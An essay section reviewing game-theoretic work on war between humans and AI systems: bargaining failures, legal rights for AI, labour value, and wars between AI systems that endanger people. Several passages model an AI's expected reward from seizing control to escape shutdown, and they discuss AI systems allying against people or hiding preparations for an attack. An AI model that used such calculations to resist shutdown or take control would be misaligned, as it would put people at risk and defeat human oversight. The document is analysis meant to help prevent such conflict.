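A bargain protects people only if both sides expect to do better by keeping it than by fighting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model of war to this problem and thinks people and AI systems would find it unusually hard to agree on a peaceful division.

People and AI systems might disagree about who would win a war between them. An AI's score on a test is a poor guide to its chances in a war, and there have been no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. People might also think of AI systems as tools that could never oppose them. If people were certain of victory, they would see no reason to negotiate.

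The AI systems would probably also be growing stronger, which would give people a reason to attack before it was too late. Some compromises would change the balance of power. For example, letting the systems improve themselves a little would make them a little harder to defeat, while an off switch would make them easier to defeat. Either side may therefore reject a deal that seems fair today because it would weaken that side in the next negotiation.

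If war began, the two sides might struggle to limit it. Goldstein gives each side a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same.

Human enemies can often settle on an obvious limit without discussing it, such as a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons. Each side also has a reason to spare the other's civilians, because it wants its own spared. But AI systems may have no civilians or cities for people to spare in return. Goldstein suggests separating civilian AI systems from military ones, or giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have something to protect and a border to observe.

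He also suggests building AI systems with very different designs, so that they would find it harder to unite against people. This might prevent the alliance Ruthenis fears, but it could also make it harder for the systems to understand one another and avoid wars among themselves.

An AI's willingness to fight also depends on how likely people are to shut it down. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns 1 unit of reward in each period. The AI values the next period's reward at *γ* times the present one's, and people shut it down with probability *p* in each period. If it cooperates, its expected reward is 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)). If it seizes control, it loses *C* units of reward and misses one period's reward but never faces shutdown again, so it gets *γ*/(1 − *γ*) − *C*.

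Suppose *γ* is 0.99 and *p* is 1%. Cooperation is then worth about 50 units to the AI, and seizing control is worth 99 units minus whatever the AI loses in the fight. The AI does better by fighting unless those losses are at least about 49 units. If *p* is only 0.1%, cooperation is worth 91 units, and losses of a little more than 8 units are enough to prevent an attack. People could therefore make themselves safer by threatening the AI less, as well as by increasing what it would lose in an attack.

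The model assumes that an attempt to seize control always succeeds, which makes fighting look more attractive than it would be in practice. Saklakov proves that no stable peace is possible if the AI loses nothing by fighting, because people who understood this would shut it down first. The proof covers only one AI. If there were others, they could defend people, which would increase what the attacker stands to lose, or join the attack, which would reduce it.

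### Legal rights for AI systems

People could promise not to shut AI systems down, but the systems might not believe them. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that people would be tempted to break such a promise because they would get nothing in return for keeping it. The paper proposes giving AI systems rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. Trade would give both people and AI systems a reason to respect these rights.

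In one model, people and AI systems each get 3,000 units if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. A peace treaty wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it.

But a court could enforce a small contract, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. Suppose each exchange gives each side 3 units. After 1,667 exchanges, each side would have gained 5,001 units, more than it could have got by attacking.

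This calculation treats distant gains as equal to immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein write that impatience would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed, but if a side is impatient enough, no number is enough. If a side values each exchange at *δ* times the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *δ*) units. This exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, a side would have to value next year's gains at least 80% as much as this year's. A patient AI could easily meet this condition, especially if it traded many times a day, but an AI that expected a rival to destroy it soon might not.

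Even when trade is worth more than attacking, trading is the better choice for each side only if the other is likely enough to trade too. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 units to each side, that chance must be at least 50%. If it is worth 10,000, a 17% chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting the rights before AI systems are dangerous, so that the systems have evidence of what people intend.

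They would not give AI systems every right that people have. A right to copy or improve themselves without oversight could quickly make the systems too powerful, and a broad right to privacy could let them hide preparations for an attack. If AI systems owned property, people could also punish them in moderation. An AI that expects people to delete it anyway has nothing to lose by breaking the law, unless it has savings that it could lose in a fine.

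There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein mention that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases the groups had similar abilities, so this is weaker evidence about trade between people and AI systems that might soon be able to do without them.

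The main objection is that a court can fine an AI only if someone can make it pay. Salib and Goldstein accept that legal rights wouldn't restrain a system that could defeat people with almost no losses of its own, and an AI might use its income to become that powerful. They reply that giving it rights would at worst have delayed a conflict that was coming anyway. This follows from their model, in which both sides attack if AI systems have no rights. But if people could have kept control of AI systems, letting those systems build up wealth might create a new danger.

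Their model also treats all AI systems as one player. With thirty separate systems, one that gained little from trade could attack even if the other twenty-nine preferred peace. The others might defend the courts because they too use them, as Hanson hopes. But they might protect only the contracts among themselves and ignore those with people.

### When human labour loses its value

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that trade keeps the peace only while people have something to sell. People could sell their land and machines to AI systems only once, and after that they would mainly have their labour to sell. Salib and Goldstein think this labour could stay valuable even if AI systems became better at every task, because of what economists call comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour may pay an accountant $300 to prepare her tax return even if she could do it herself in half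 an hour, because she could earn $500 from legal work in that time.

The same could be true of an AI that is short of computer chips. Suppose an hour of chip time is worth 100 units to the AI in research. A robot would need one chip-hour to repair a server, while a person would need ten hours but no chips. The AI gains by hiring the person for less than 100 units, even though the robot is faster. If the AI gets better at research, its chip time becomes more valuable and it can afford to pay the person more.

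The result is different if the AI is short of something people need to live. Suppose energy is scarce, and the robot uses 1 unit to do the repair, while a person doing the same job uses 5 units to stay alive. The AI then saves energy by using the robot. It also has a reason to take the energy people live on, as Salib and Goldstein recognise.

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a wage that people can live on. If chips become so plentiful that an hour of chip time is worth only 2 units, the AI will pay at most 2 units for the repair. A person who needs 5 units to live on during those ten hours can still make the trade, but it won't pay enough to survive.

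Salib and Goldstein suggest that laws could stop AI systems from improving at tasks that people do better, or that new technology could make people more capable. Such laws would be hard to maintain if countries without them grew faster. People could instead keep their land and power stations and live on the rent. They would then depend on AI systems to keep respecting their property, because a system that seized a power station would get the same electricity without paying.

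### People as bystanders in AI conflicts

Even if every AI system respected people's property, people could die in a war between two of them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn of such civilian casualties and acknowledge that if conflicts between AI systems were persistent, gambling once on a single system might be safer.

Small risks add up when there are many possible wars. If each of the 435 pairs among thirty systems has a 0.01% chance per year of fighting a war that kills nearly everyone, the chance of at least one such war is about 4% a year and 89% over fifty years. That is almost as bad as the 90% chance that a single system would not be aligned. If each pair's annual chance is 0.001%, the risk over fifty years falls to 20%. The case for many systems therefore depends heavily on how rare these wars would be, and nobody has a reliable estimate.

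AI systems might fight more readily than people would like because they wouldn't bear most of the losses. In the bargaining model, the more destructive a war would be, the more deals both sides would prefer to fighting, but each side counts only the losses it cares about. If two systems would each lose 1 unit in a war and people would lose 50, systems indifferent to people would bargain as if the total loss were 2. They might also use weapons that don't harm machines, such as engineered diseases.

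Goldstein points out that data centres may be in cities, so an attack on them could kill many people. He is discussing a war between AI and humanity, but people living near a data centre would be in the same danger if a rival AI attacked it.

Aligned systems would count harm to people as a loss, which would make them less willing to fight and easier to threaten. Suppose systems A and B dispute a prize of 20 units, have equal chances of winning a war, and would each lose 1 unit by fighting. A also counts the harm to people as a loss of 10 units. War is then worth 10 − 1 − 10 = −1 units to A on average, so A would rather give up the whole prize than fight. Elara-3 accepts a smaller share for a similar reason in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario. People's advocates might therefore have less bargaining power than one would expect from how many there are.

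Advocates would have a stronger position if people were harder to hurt. Countries could build data centres far from cities, give hospitals and water systems their own electricity supply, and stockpile food and protective equipment. In the example, if these measures cut the harm to people from 10 units to 2, A would expect 7 units from war and could refuse any deal that offered less.
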